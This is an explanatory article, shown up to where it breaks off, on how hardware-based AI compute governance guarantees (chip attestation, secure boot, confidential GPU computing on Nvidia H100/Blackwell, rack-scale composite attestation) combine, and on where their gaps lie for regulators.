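# How governance guarantees combine across AI chips, servers and data centers

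## The layers of AI compute and how one guarantee rests on another

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the hardware it runs on: the specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and operate large models. Chips are convenient to regulate because they are physical objects that draw power, sit in buildings and come from a handful of factories, whereas software and data are easy to copy and hard to count. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and US export controls limit who may buy the most capable chips. Outsiders have trouble checking the facts these rules depend on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report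 themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to test them.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are one proposed remedy. The term covers any function built into or attached to AI hardware that reports or restricts how the hardware is used. A chip might sign a statement about its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device), answer timed messages that bound its distance from a known server, or stop working when a license runs out. Each of these gives someone outside the building a guarantee that depends on other conditions. For example, a statement about firmware can be trusted only if the key that signs it has stayed secret, and a timed answer locates a chip only if that chip sent it.

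### From die to data center

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits; on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, it holds 80 billion transistors. The package connects the die to its memory and to the rest of the server. Together they make up the chip, the lowest layer at which a control can be placed. The next layer is the server, a box with several GPUs, the ordinary processors (CPUs) that host them, network cards, and a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that handles power and firmware. Racks hold servers and the switches between them. The facility is the building, including its power supply, entrances and location.

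At the chip layer, the basic claim is that the chip is genuine, meaning that its die contains a secret key which the manufacturer put there or vouched for, and that nobody else has a copy. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* notes that packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery may give as many as ten parties access to the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the threats from design through fabrication and concludes that no single countermeasure protects well enough. Even a genuine die can end up in the wrong product. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-center AI work. A check on the die alone would have passed those cards. The paper suggests pairing, in which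 components compare identifiers and refuse to run in a new combination.

A typical claim about a server is that it runs approved firmware. This claim depends directly on the chip layer, because the firmware report is signed with the chip's key. Souppaya and co-authors at NIST, the US standards institute, describe the physical platform as the first layer of any layered security, whose protections help people trust the controls above it.

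Guarantees at the rack level add a different kind of claim, that the inventory is complete. A signed report can show that a GPU is present, but no number of them can show that every GPU has sent one. O'Gara and colleagues call this problem selective reporting and point out that a component inside the machine can't easily solve it. A host CPU has information about the devices and network ports in its own server but may have none about the cluster as a whole, and switches and network cards only receive information about their direct neighbors. Standards for composite devices, in which one component gathers the reports of the others, help only with components that someone already expects to find.

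At the facility level, the claim is that the hardware is where its owner declared it to be. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center for inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China. The smuggler didn't need to compromise a chip or forge a signature, because the inspection only established where the chips were that day, and the claim wrongly assumed they would stay there.

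### Booting a machine and reporting on it

Most technical guarantees about a computer depend on the first code it runs after being switched on, because that code can interfere with everything that runs later. Engineers have two ways to control what runs first.

Secure boot blocks unapproved code by checking the digital signature on each piece of code and running it only if the signature is correct. According to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, a hardware component checks the first piece of firmware, and each later piece, up to the operating system's kernel, then goes through the same kind of check in turn.

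Measured boot records what a machine loads, without blocking any of it, so that an outsider can inspect the record later. Each stage computes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the next stage before starting it, and stores the result where the later stage cannot change it. This record can expose a problem that secure boot misses. A signature shows that the vendor released a piece of firmware at some time, so an old version with a known flaw may pass secure boot. Someone could detect the old version from the measured boot record, but only by requesting the record and comparing it with a current list.

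Both chains start from a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. On the H100, according to Ansari, the root of trust consists of keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, and secure boot and signed reports build on them. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a given guarantee to hold, and it nearly always includes more than the root of trust. For the claim "this GPU runs approved firmware", it includes the fused key, the first boot code, the factory process that installed the key, the list of approved versions, and the computer that checks the firmware against that list.

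In attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and state, which somebody else then checks. In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a common vocabulary for attestation as RFC 9334. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes four roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence, meaning signed measurements. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the approved measurements, and issues a verdict. The relying party acts on the verdict. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign correctly.

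Suppose a data center operator has promised a regulator to run only approved firmware. To check, the regulator's verifier sends one of the GPUs a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. The GPU signs the nonce together with the measurements from its last boot and returns them. The verifier checks that the manufacturer's certificate covers the signing key, that the nonce is the one it sent (so that an old report can't pass for a new one), and that the measurements match reference values. It then signs a verdict for the regulator, the relying party, which must still decide how to act on it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that allows only the laptops it owns onto its network, rather than every healthy laptop of the same make. Similarly, a regulator can't assume that a GPU is licensed because it passed the verifier's checks.

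Each of these checks has a gap that matters for governance. The nonce shows that the device signed the report after the verifier asked, but not that it took the measurements then. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values may date from boot, long before. The device's state can also change just after it sends the report. An abstract among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible providers of the approved measurements. That is sensible for a company checking its own laptops, but in a regulatory setting it could mean that the regulated party supplies the values used to check its own devices.

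Birkholz and colleagues describe installing signing keys at the factory as a recursive problem, because protecting a key in transit takes another key, which somebody also had to install securely. The recursion ends with physical protection, which they say can range from carefully controlled areas within the silicon to a whole facility with locked doors and limited access. A device can avoid part of this problem by generating its own key pair, but the manufacturer must then make sure that the public key it certifies came from that device.

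### Chains, backups and shared weak points

Suppose that a regulator wants to know whether a particular licensed GPU is running approved firmware at its declared site. The chip must be genuine, the firmware report must be sound, and the location check must be sound. One failure is enough to sink the conclusion. Reliability engineers call this a series system; the engineering statistics handbook from NIST describes it as a system that fails at the first component failure, and assumes that components fail independently. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each part holds, the chance that the whole claim holds is their product:

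p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If three layers are each sound with probability 0.95, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.95³ = 0.857, or about one chance in seven that the claim is wrong. With ten such layers, the probability that all are sound falls to 0.599. For three layers to reach 0.95 together, each would need to be sound with probability of about 0.983.

The picture changes if any one mechanism would do. A regulator who wants only to learn that chips have left a site might learn it from a timed network check, from an inspector, or from the building's electricity meter. Engineers call this arrangement parallel, and it fails only if everything in it fails. The chance of that is the product of the separate chances of failure:

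(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For the same three layers, the probability that all of them fail is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* gives the formula for the reliability of a system of three parts in parallel, which subtracts this product from one to get 0.999875. The failure rate is therefore 14 percent if the claim needs all three layers to work, but about 0.01 percent if it needs only one.

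Real schemes combine chains and backups, and a backup only helps the link it backs up. Adding a second, independent location check of the same quality to the three-link chain above raises the location link from 0.95 to 0.9975. The whole chain improves only from 0.857 to 0.900, because the chip and the firmware report are no more reliable than before.

The particular figure of 0.95 doesn't mean much, because nobody has measured such a number for an AI governance mechanism. It is also unclear how to measure it, since these mechanisms have to withstand attackers who choose which part to attack. The cost of an attack is probably a better measure. Breaking a chain costs as much as breaking its cheapest link, while getting past a set of real alternatives costs the sum of defeating each one. Both measures lead to the same conclusion about structure.

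The parallel formula is also the more fragile of the two because it depends so heavily on independence. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page in an engineering-software company's reliability guide, warns that two redundant parts may not be independent if both take the same mechanical shock. AI hardware has similar dependencies. Ansari describes proposals to use the H100's trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the host's software cannot read or alter, both to report on workloads and to confirm location. These two checks are not independent because they rely on the same fused keys. Anyone who extracted the keys could falsify both, and the chance of joint failure would rise from the multiplied figure toward that of a single part.

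Repeating a safeguard does not protect against a weakness that every copy shares. One design that Ansari reviews spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to halt part of its logic when a license runs out. An attacker who physically alters one block still has to deal with the rest, so the redundancy helps against physical tampering. But all the blocks follow the same design and accept licenses signed by the same authority, so the redundancy does not help against a design flaw or an attacker who obtains the authority's signing key.

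A diagram of a governance scheme usually shows chains and backups, because designers draw them on purpose, but it seldom shows hidden dependencies. To find these, an analyst has to search the trusted computing base of each mechanism for anything that appears in more than one, such as a key, a vendor, an update service or a crew of technicians.

### The owner as adversary

Most of the security hardware in today's AI servers comes from confidential computing, a commercial technology for renting computers from owners the renter does not fully trust. A hospital that processes patient records on a cloud provider's machines, for example, wants assurance that neither the provider's software nor an intruder who has taken it over can read them. The TEE provides this assurance by protecting the tenant (the hospital) from the host (the provider).

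The protection has always had a limit: according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current products assume that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access to the hardware will not attack it. These assumptions are reasonable for the hospital. A large cloud provider keeps strangers out of its buildings and would lose its customers if its own staff were caught tampering with servers.

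In governance, the party under scrutiny owns the chips, controls access to the building and employs the technicians. As O'Gara and colleagues write, "the users themselves could be attackers." In the commercial case, the facility layer supports the chip layer because locked doors make up for the chip's weakness against physical attack. When the owner is the adversary, those doors keep the inspector out and give the owner time and privacy to attack the chip. The same chip may therefore be secure enough for commercial use but not for governance.

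For years, phone makers have sold hardware designed to resist tampering by its owner. Birkholz and colleagues mention phones and login devices, whose users must not be able to extract the signing keys. It is uncertain how far experience with these devices applies to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the research on physical attacks concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure around it has to release the heat while still preventing physical access.

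Much of the current discussion starts from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS paper in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers treated the chip's owner as a serious opponent. They proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that existing chips already had many of the parts, but conceded that commercial versions are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. They estimated that leading firms could close that gap with 18 months to four years of work.

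The module sits on the chip, but the proposal also called for tracking who owns the chips and, where needed, inspecting them for tampering. The chip-level guarantee therefore depended on an ownership register and on access to the building. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, extended the idea by proposing a "guarantee processor" on the device that would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behavior. The hardware has progressed more slowly than the designs. In April 2026, 27 months after the CNAS report, Ansari still listed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that need research and lack working prototypes. This suggests that anyone who counted the CNAS estimate from publication was too hopeful, but it doesn't refute the estimate, which counted from the start of serious engineering effort.

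How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking, and Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors, who want to save on licenses or avoid reporting, mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware or reshape their workloads to escape classification. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, can in principle counter these methods. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can add selective physical attacks, some with equipment that anyone can buy. States have semiconductor laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits.

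Ansari does not require governance hardware to withstand all of this. For the first two tiers, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. For states, the standard is tamper evidence, meaning that an attack should leave traces an inspector can later find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly monitors declared nuclear material without making its diversion physically impossible. Scale is also part of the argument, because opening and editing chips one at a time is slow, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for thousands of them, even for a state.

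There are two difficulties with this. First, evidence of tampering deters only attackers who mind being found out. The CNAS report distinguishes minimally adversarial settings, where attackers spend little and strongly wish to avoid discovery, from covertly adversarial ones, where they spend a lot but still hope to stay hidden, and openly adversarial ones, where they no longer care. A state may be covertly adversarial while a treaty holds and openly adversarial once it decides to leave. Tamper evidence works in the covert setting if inspectors get in. In the open setting it cannot stop the attacker, though it shows the other parties what has happened, which may be very useful. Second, the argument from scale has exceptions. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices might bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, so an attacker would not need to alter thousands.

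The other difficulty, which Ansari raises directly, is supply-chain compromise, the more serious threat from a state. A backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging would appear in every chip of a production run. Such a chip would start up normally and sign valid reports, and its server and rack would pass their own checks. No seal would be broken, because nobody would need to open anything after the chip left the factory. Ansari mentions cross-section analysis of sample chips as one way to find evidence of tampering, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden circuits harder to find. They also suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that an attacker who defeats one reaches only a fraction of the chips in use.

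## Joining a GPU to a protected virtual machine on its host

The smallest combination of guarantees in an AI server covers one GPU and its host CPU. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. A company that runs its model on someone else's servers can deliver the model encrypted and, as Nvidia describes on its developer site, have a key service release the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The servers' owner then never holds a readable copy.

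Nvidia has published only fragments of the design. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together much of the rest in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with eight H100s and an AMD host CPU, and assigned one H100 to a protected virtual machine. Only Nvidia's kernel-level driver code is open source, so they added logging to it, recorded the encryption calls that the closed software made to a public library, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. They labeled their guesses about components they couldn't observe. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at the MLSys conference.

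### Why the GPU needs a protected CPU

A GPU relies on software on the CPU, called the driver, to load its code and data, start each job and collect the results. The data therefore sit in the CPU's memory before they reach the GPU, and an owner who could read that memory could get them without attacking the GPU. So Nvidia's feature works only with a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which is a whole virtual machine inside the CPU's trusted execution environment. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a temporary key, so the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can't read it.

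The CPU protects only its own memory. Devices commonly read and write a computer's memory without going through the CPU, and any of them might be hostile, so a CPU with these features blocks them from a CVM's private memory. A GPU also has to hold its data in readable form to compute on it. This leaves two protected areas joined by an unprotected connection, PCIe, which is the standard link between a CPU and its devices.

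The design should withstand an attacker who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, can load other firmware onto the GPU, and can tap the PCIe connection. It does not protect against someone who opens the GPU's package and probes the wiring between the die and its memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model treats such an attack as highly impractical, so the H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted and relies on access rules to keep others out. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

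### From power-on to the ready state

Setup starts with secure boot, because the host could have replaced any of the GPU's firmware. A separate Microchip controller, on boards that have one, checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor, and that processor's built-in boot code checks it too. The driver inside the CVM then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The driver has to place this firmware in memory that the host can alter, so the foundation processor verifies the signature on the first part before running it, and the first part verifies the rest. SEC2, a processor that Nvidia designed for confidential computing, comes last. It checks signed commands and wipes memory.

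Next, the driver and the system processor agree on a shared secret using SPDM, an industry protocol by which a component proves its identity, reports measurements and sets up an encrypted session. A Diffie-Hellman exchange lets them compute the same secret without sending it across PCIe. They then derive 44 session keys from the secret: six for traffic with the system processor, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines that move bulk data. Each copy engine has two keys for the driver and two for applications, one for each direction. Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks, but anyone with the original secret can derive all 44.

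The CVM and the GPU can then exchange data over PCIe. Neither can access the other's private memory, so they use staging buffers, regions of ordinary memory that the host can also read. To send a model to the GPU, the CVM encrypts it in private memory and copies the result to a staging buffer. The GPU then fetches the encrypted model and decrypts it inside its own protected region. The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag that reveals any change made in transit. Both ends also count messages, so an attacker who records a valid message and resends it only produces an error.

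Encrypting the connection would achieve little if the host could read the GPU's memory directly through its PCIe address windows. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from the protected region, which can take up about 90 percent of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues tested the register blocking by reading all 16 megabytes of register space, four bytes at a time, in both modes. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of about 4.2 million reads returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 reads (0.02 percent) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. Nvidia has not documented what those 1,042 fields do, and the team called on the company to explain why they must stay visible.

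The next step is attestation. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that applications can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. Attestation catches outdated firmware that secure boot lets through. It also covers the GPU's confidential-computing settings, which anyone who controls the host can change.

### Five certificates and 64 records

The verifier is normally a program inside the CVM, so the tenant checks the GPU for itself. The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. The first is an attestation certificate, which authenticates the key that signs the report. The secret key fused into this GPU signs that certificate, and the second certificate, for device identity, authenticates the fused key. The other three belong to Nvidia's provisioning authority, the GPU model, and Nvidia's root authority, where the chain ends.

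The GPU supplies the attestation and identity certificates, and the driver supplies the rest of the certificate chain. Since an attacker might have tampered with the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It then queries an Nvidia server to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The GPU computes its attestation key at each boot by combining the fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so a GPU with different firmware gets a different key. It uses this key to sign the report, which contains 64 records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A further block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to download Nvidia's signed lists of reference values. The verifier then compares the records with these values, and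 the GPU fails if any record doesn't match.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to the ready state. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide*, the driver sets this state to track whether the system has passed attestation. If someone clears it afterwards, the driver fails to load, and recovering requires resetting the whole virtual machine. The ready state therefore depends on software that the tenant controls. It keeps an honest tenant from using a GPU that hasn't passed, but gives nobody else evidence that the GPU passed.

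Nvidia certifies the identity key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A tenant who trusts Nvidia may not mind, but these checks are not independent safeguards against an intruder inside Nvidia's signing systems, who could approve a false firmware image and its reference value together.

### What the study found on each data path

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data or commands travel between the CVM and the GPU and examined what a hostile host could learn or change on each.

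| Data path | Protection | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the system processor | Encryption of the contents | Details of the command queue, including pointers that set the order |
| Memory transfers through the system processor | Encryption of the contents | How long each transfer takes |
| Reports of memory errors | Encryption of the contents | A pointer that moves when a new report arrives |
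| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Signatures on the setup commands, encryption of later ones | The setup commands, their queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Signatures on the wipe commands | The commands (read only) and the completion signals |
| Applications written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform | Session keys, probably for code and data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

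The most serious finding is that a host could infer the type of a driver command with high accuracy from the unencrypted queue details. It could also alter the pointers to make the GPU run commands in a different order, repeat them or skip them. The attacker needs no special equipment, only control of the host's software, which the threat model already grants. The design encrypted the contents of each message but assumed that the information around it was harmless. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting that information as well.

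Their evidence on timing is more limited. They recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one CVM and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. A host that times transfers could tell large ones from small ones. They did not show that a tenant's data could be recovered this way, but they suggest making all transfers take equal time or adding random delays.

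On the unified-memory path, the preprint classed tampering with the setup queue as denial of service, since SEC2 would reject any altered command. The later version classes it as an information leak and a partial integrity weakness. The host could also alter the signals that report when memory wiping is complete, but the team did not demonstrate that this would leave a tenant's data behind. They rated the risk from error reports as low because such errors are rare.

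None of the experiments extracted a model or a tenant's data. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but their paper mentions no reply. Older drivers reused another key for memory wiping, while newer ones use a separate key, but the researchers don't connect that change with their report to Nvidia.

Because Nvidia's firmware is closed, the team could not answer some basic questions. Nvidia's patents assign the attestation report to SEC2, while a company presentation assigns it to the foundation processor. The team could not observe the order in which the system processor and SEC2 hand over to each other at boot. Nvidia has not explained why SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt. The largest unknown is CUDA, since it carries the tenant's programs and data. The team could see which keys the CUDA software fetched but had to guess how it used them. A matching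 hash proves that a GPU runs the firmware Nvidia approved, but outsiders have little way to judge whether that firmware is sound.

### When the virtual machine is compromised

The GPU's protection depends on the CVM being secure. The driver, which holds the 44 keys, and the verifier both run inside it. An intruder who gains full control of the CVM can take the keys from the driver, read whatever the GPU sends back, and submit commands with valid signatures, which the GPU will accept. The GPU's firmware remains intact, and a fresh attestation report would confirm this.

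Such an intruder may not need to break any hardware. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) considers clouds that manage CVMs through Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. With only ordinary administrator access, a Kubernetes administrator can open a session with full privileges inside a CVM and read sensitive data there. Because the provider's management software has a legitimate way in, the CVM does not keep out everyone who works for the provider, though a tenant may assume it does.

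Schambach and colleagues respond by protecting the individual application. A module in the CVM's kernel measures the application, and a separate service releases decryption keys only if the measurement matches the tenant's policy. The kernel also blocks attempts to copy out the application's memory. This protection still depends on the CPU, because the platform measures the module when the CVM boots.

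Damage spreads less easily in the other direction, from the GPU to the CVM. With staging buffers, a compromised GPU can misuse whatever the CVM sends it, but the CPU still blocks it from the CVM's private memory, so secrets that the tenant never sends to the GPU stay protected. Data sent to the GPU are protected only if the CPU, the software in the CVM and the GPU are all uncompromised.

### Direct trusted I/O on Blackwell and later GPUs

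Staging buffers slow transfers because software has to encrypt and copy the data passing through them. Developers also have to decide which items need encryption, and the exposed queue details show how they can miss some. Trusted I/O is meant to replace staging buffers by letting the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe connection.

Both the CPU and the GPU have to support this method of joining a GPU to a confidential virtual machine (CVM). A security manager on the CPU side first uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the GPU. A protocol called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how the GPU joins and leaves the CVM. Once the CVM accepts the GPU, a PCIe feature called Integrity and Data Encryption protects commands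 and data in transit and marks the packets that belong to the trusted session. The CPU continues to check that the GPU reaches only the memory of the CVM that accepted it.

This should close many of the gaps that Gu and colleagues found, since most of them arise from queues and signals in memory that the host can reach. But it also removes the barrier that protected the CVM from its own GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that in Intel's version, the GPU must join the CVM's trusted computing base before it gets direct access. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could then expose private memory on the CPU side as well, so an error in the GPU's attestation would do more harm than it does now.

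The technology has been slow to arrive. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described TDISP in one passage as available for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs and software, and in another as a future feature. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for Nvidia's driver 590, under which Hopper and Blackwell supported only staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026, with more planned for later releases. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends encryption to every connection among 72 GPUs in a rack.

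Current performance figures therefore come from systems that use staging buffers. The early Hopper results are now mainly of historical interest. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found very little slowdown in computation inside the GPU and traced the overhead to transfers over PCIe. A 2025 study of Hopper by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also found that computation ran within a few percent of normal speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) then measured Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU, on a host with Intel TDX.

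| Test on one B300 | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,573.70 TFLOPS | 1,569.81 TFLOPS | −0.2% |
| Sustained transfer, CPU to GPU | 55.48 GB/s | 11.26 GB/s | −80% |
| Serving GPT-OSS-120B at a fixed, low request rate | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Serving Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| Serving Gemma-4-26B, a mixture-of-experts model | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |
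| Delay before the first token when saved context returns from CPU memory | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

The slowdown depends on how often a program moves data between the CPU and GPU. Yin and Wang measured a fixed delay of roughly 330 microseconds for each copy to the GPU, however small, and found that transfers that normally overlap have to wait for one another. A faster GPU finishes its work sooner while the delay stays the same, so it loses a larger share of its performance. The loss was about 10 percent on Nvidia's slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 percent on the B300, though the two tests used different software builds.

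Better software can recover much of this loss. Changing one scheduling option closed 57 percent of the gap in one test, and a loader designed for confidential mode cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. Yin and Wang work for Phala Network, a vendor in this field, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs. They trust these figures for large effects but not for small differences.

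Schambach and colleagues report a much higher overhead on an H200, a later Hopper GPU. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the throughput overhead was 62.8 percent with one request at a time and 35.0 percent with batches of 64. They compared against an ordinary virtual machine with neither CPU nor GPU protection, so the figures include the overhead of both. The small model probably also raised the overhead, because the GPU had less computing to do between transfers.

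Nobody in these studies measured TDISP. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect it to be faster because it eliminates a copy, but give no figures.

### What a tenant learns and what a regulator would learn

This design lets a tenant who distrusts the host use its own verifier to check that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia device, runs approved firmware and is in confidential mode. The session keys keep the host's software from reading the tenant's data. The tenant must still trust Nvidia, the CPU maker and the data center's physical security. The tenant has good reason to run the verifier honestly, because cheating would put its own data at risk.

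A regulator can't rely on that verdict when it is scrutinizing the tenant. It would have to send its own nonce and check the certificates and the 64 records itself. The report format doesn't prevent this, since the GPU signs the report and the tenant can't forge the signature without the key. The check would work even if the CVM were compromised.

A valid answer would show that some genuine H100 with approved firmware, in confidential mode, signed the report after the regulator asked. It would not show how many other GPUs the tenant has, or where this one is, because a tenant could relay a report from a machine elsewhere. A tenant and a host who cooperate can also switch off confidential mode between checks, and the GPU will go on running programs. They have a reason to do this because confidential mode reduces performance.

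A larger gap is that the records cover firmware and settings but not the workload, so they would look the same whether the tenant was serving a chatbot or training a model above a legal threshold. Confidential mode can even make oversight harder, because it hides the tenant's work from the host and therefore from any monitor that a regulator installs there. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that it disables the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

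To learn about the workload, a regulator could approve the software inside the CVM and have the CPU attest to it. Schambach and colleagues' module for measuring applications suggests how this might work, but they built it to protect tenants from administrators. The regulator would need the approved software to resist tampering by the tenant. A tenant with full privileges could alter it after boot without changing the boot measurements. The regulator would also need a reliable link between the CPU's report and the GPU's.

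The physical assumptions are most problematic if the tenant and host work together. The two have no reason to steal the tenant's own data, but they would gain from extracting a GPU's fused secret, which would let them sign reports for firmware the GPU isn't running. Gu and colleagues did not test this attack because the threat model they examined excludes anyone who opens the chip package. A regulator would have to guard against it by other means, such as tamper-evident seals and building inspections.

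## Checking every component of a rack-scale AI server

A GPU's own report covers only the GPU. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a machine that fills a whole rack. Its 18 compute trays hold 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. Nine switch trays connect the GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link, so that software can use all 72 almost as one. Each tray also contains several smaller processors with their own firmware. A regulator who wants to know that the rack runs approved firmware needs evidence from every one of these components and a rule for combining it. Engineers call this composite attestation.

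A GB200 can't join its GPUs to a confidential virtual machine as described in the last section, because its Grace CPU doesn't support confidential computing. Nvidia's processor comparison table lists the feature as "NA" for Grace and as supported for its successor, Vera. The rack can still report which firmware its parts run, which is all that a rule about approved firmware requires.

### Which parts can report

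Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the attesting parts of a switch tray. Most are external roots of trust, which are security chips that sit beside a component and measure its firmware. The sixth part listed is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and signs what a machine loaded at boot.

| Attesting part | Number per tray | What its report covers |
|---|---|---|
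| Root of trust for the baseboard management controller (BMC) | 1 | The BMC's firmware |
| Root of trust for the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | 1 | The FPGA's configuration |
| Root of trust for the tray's CPU | 1 | The UEFI firmware that starts the CPU |
| Root of trust for an NVSwitch, the chip that routes NVLink traffic | 2 | That switch chip's firmware |
| TPM | 1 | The operating system's bootloaders and some UEFI settings |

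The first five report through SPDM, which GPUs also use. The TPM signs a different kind of statement, called a quote. Its evidence ends with the bootloaders, so it does not cover what the running operating system does.

The closest public counterpart for compute trays seems to be the firmware inventory in Nvidia's release notes. Nvidia's *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents* lists firmware for the GPUs, the CPUs, an FPGA, a CPLD (a simpler programmable chip), the external roots of trust and a second management controller. It also lists software for two kinds of network device, ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3. Nvidia's release notes for the same rack add the BMC, which has its own root of trust. The compute tray of the newer GB300 also has a TPM, according to Nvidia's *Appendix B*.

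An inventory like this lists the firmware but not which parts can sign a report about it. Anyone writing a checklist for a compute tray therefore has to work out part of it from other documents or ask Nvidia.

### One request from nonce to signed report

Suppose a regulator's verifier needs a report on one switch chip. The verifier connects to the tray's BMC through a dedicated management network port and logs in through Redfish, an industry-standard web interface for managing servers. The BMC returns a list of the components it can query. The verifier picks the switch chip's root of trust and downloads its certificate chain, which ends at an Nvidia certificate authority. It then sends a fresh nonce and requests all measurements.

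The BMC opens a task, gives the verifier an address for following its progress, and passes the request to the root of trust over the tray's internal wiring. The root of trust signs the nonce and the measurements with a private key that only it holds, and returns the result to the BMC. Once the task finishes, the verifier downloads the signed block and checks it much as it would a GPU's report. The verifier has to repeat the exchange for the other four roots of trust and collect the TPM's quote separately, since the TPM does not appear in Nvidia's example Redfish list.

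The BMC can't alter a report without breaking its signature. However, Nvidia notes that the outside verifier deals only with the BMC and can't see how reports are collected inside the tray. A compromised BMC could withhold a report, delay it or substitute one from another machine, and BMCs have a poor security record.

Nvidia also offers the same five reports through the switch's operating system. This second path is probably not an independent check on the first. The BMC generates a nonce if the caller doesn't supply one, which suggests that these requests pass through the BMC too.

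### From many reports to one verdict

RFC 9334, the IETF's attestation vocabulary, calls a machine like this a composite device, meaning that its trustworthiness depends on all its parts, each of which produces its own evidence. RFC 9334 gives the example of a large network router with cards in several slots, where only the main card can communicate with the verifier. The main card, called the lead attester, collects the other cards' evidence and produces final evidence for the whole router, or it can appraise the other cards itself and pass on the results.

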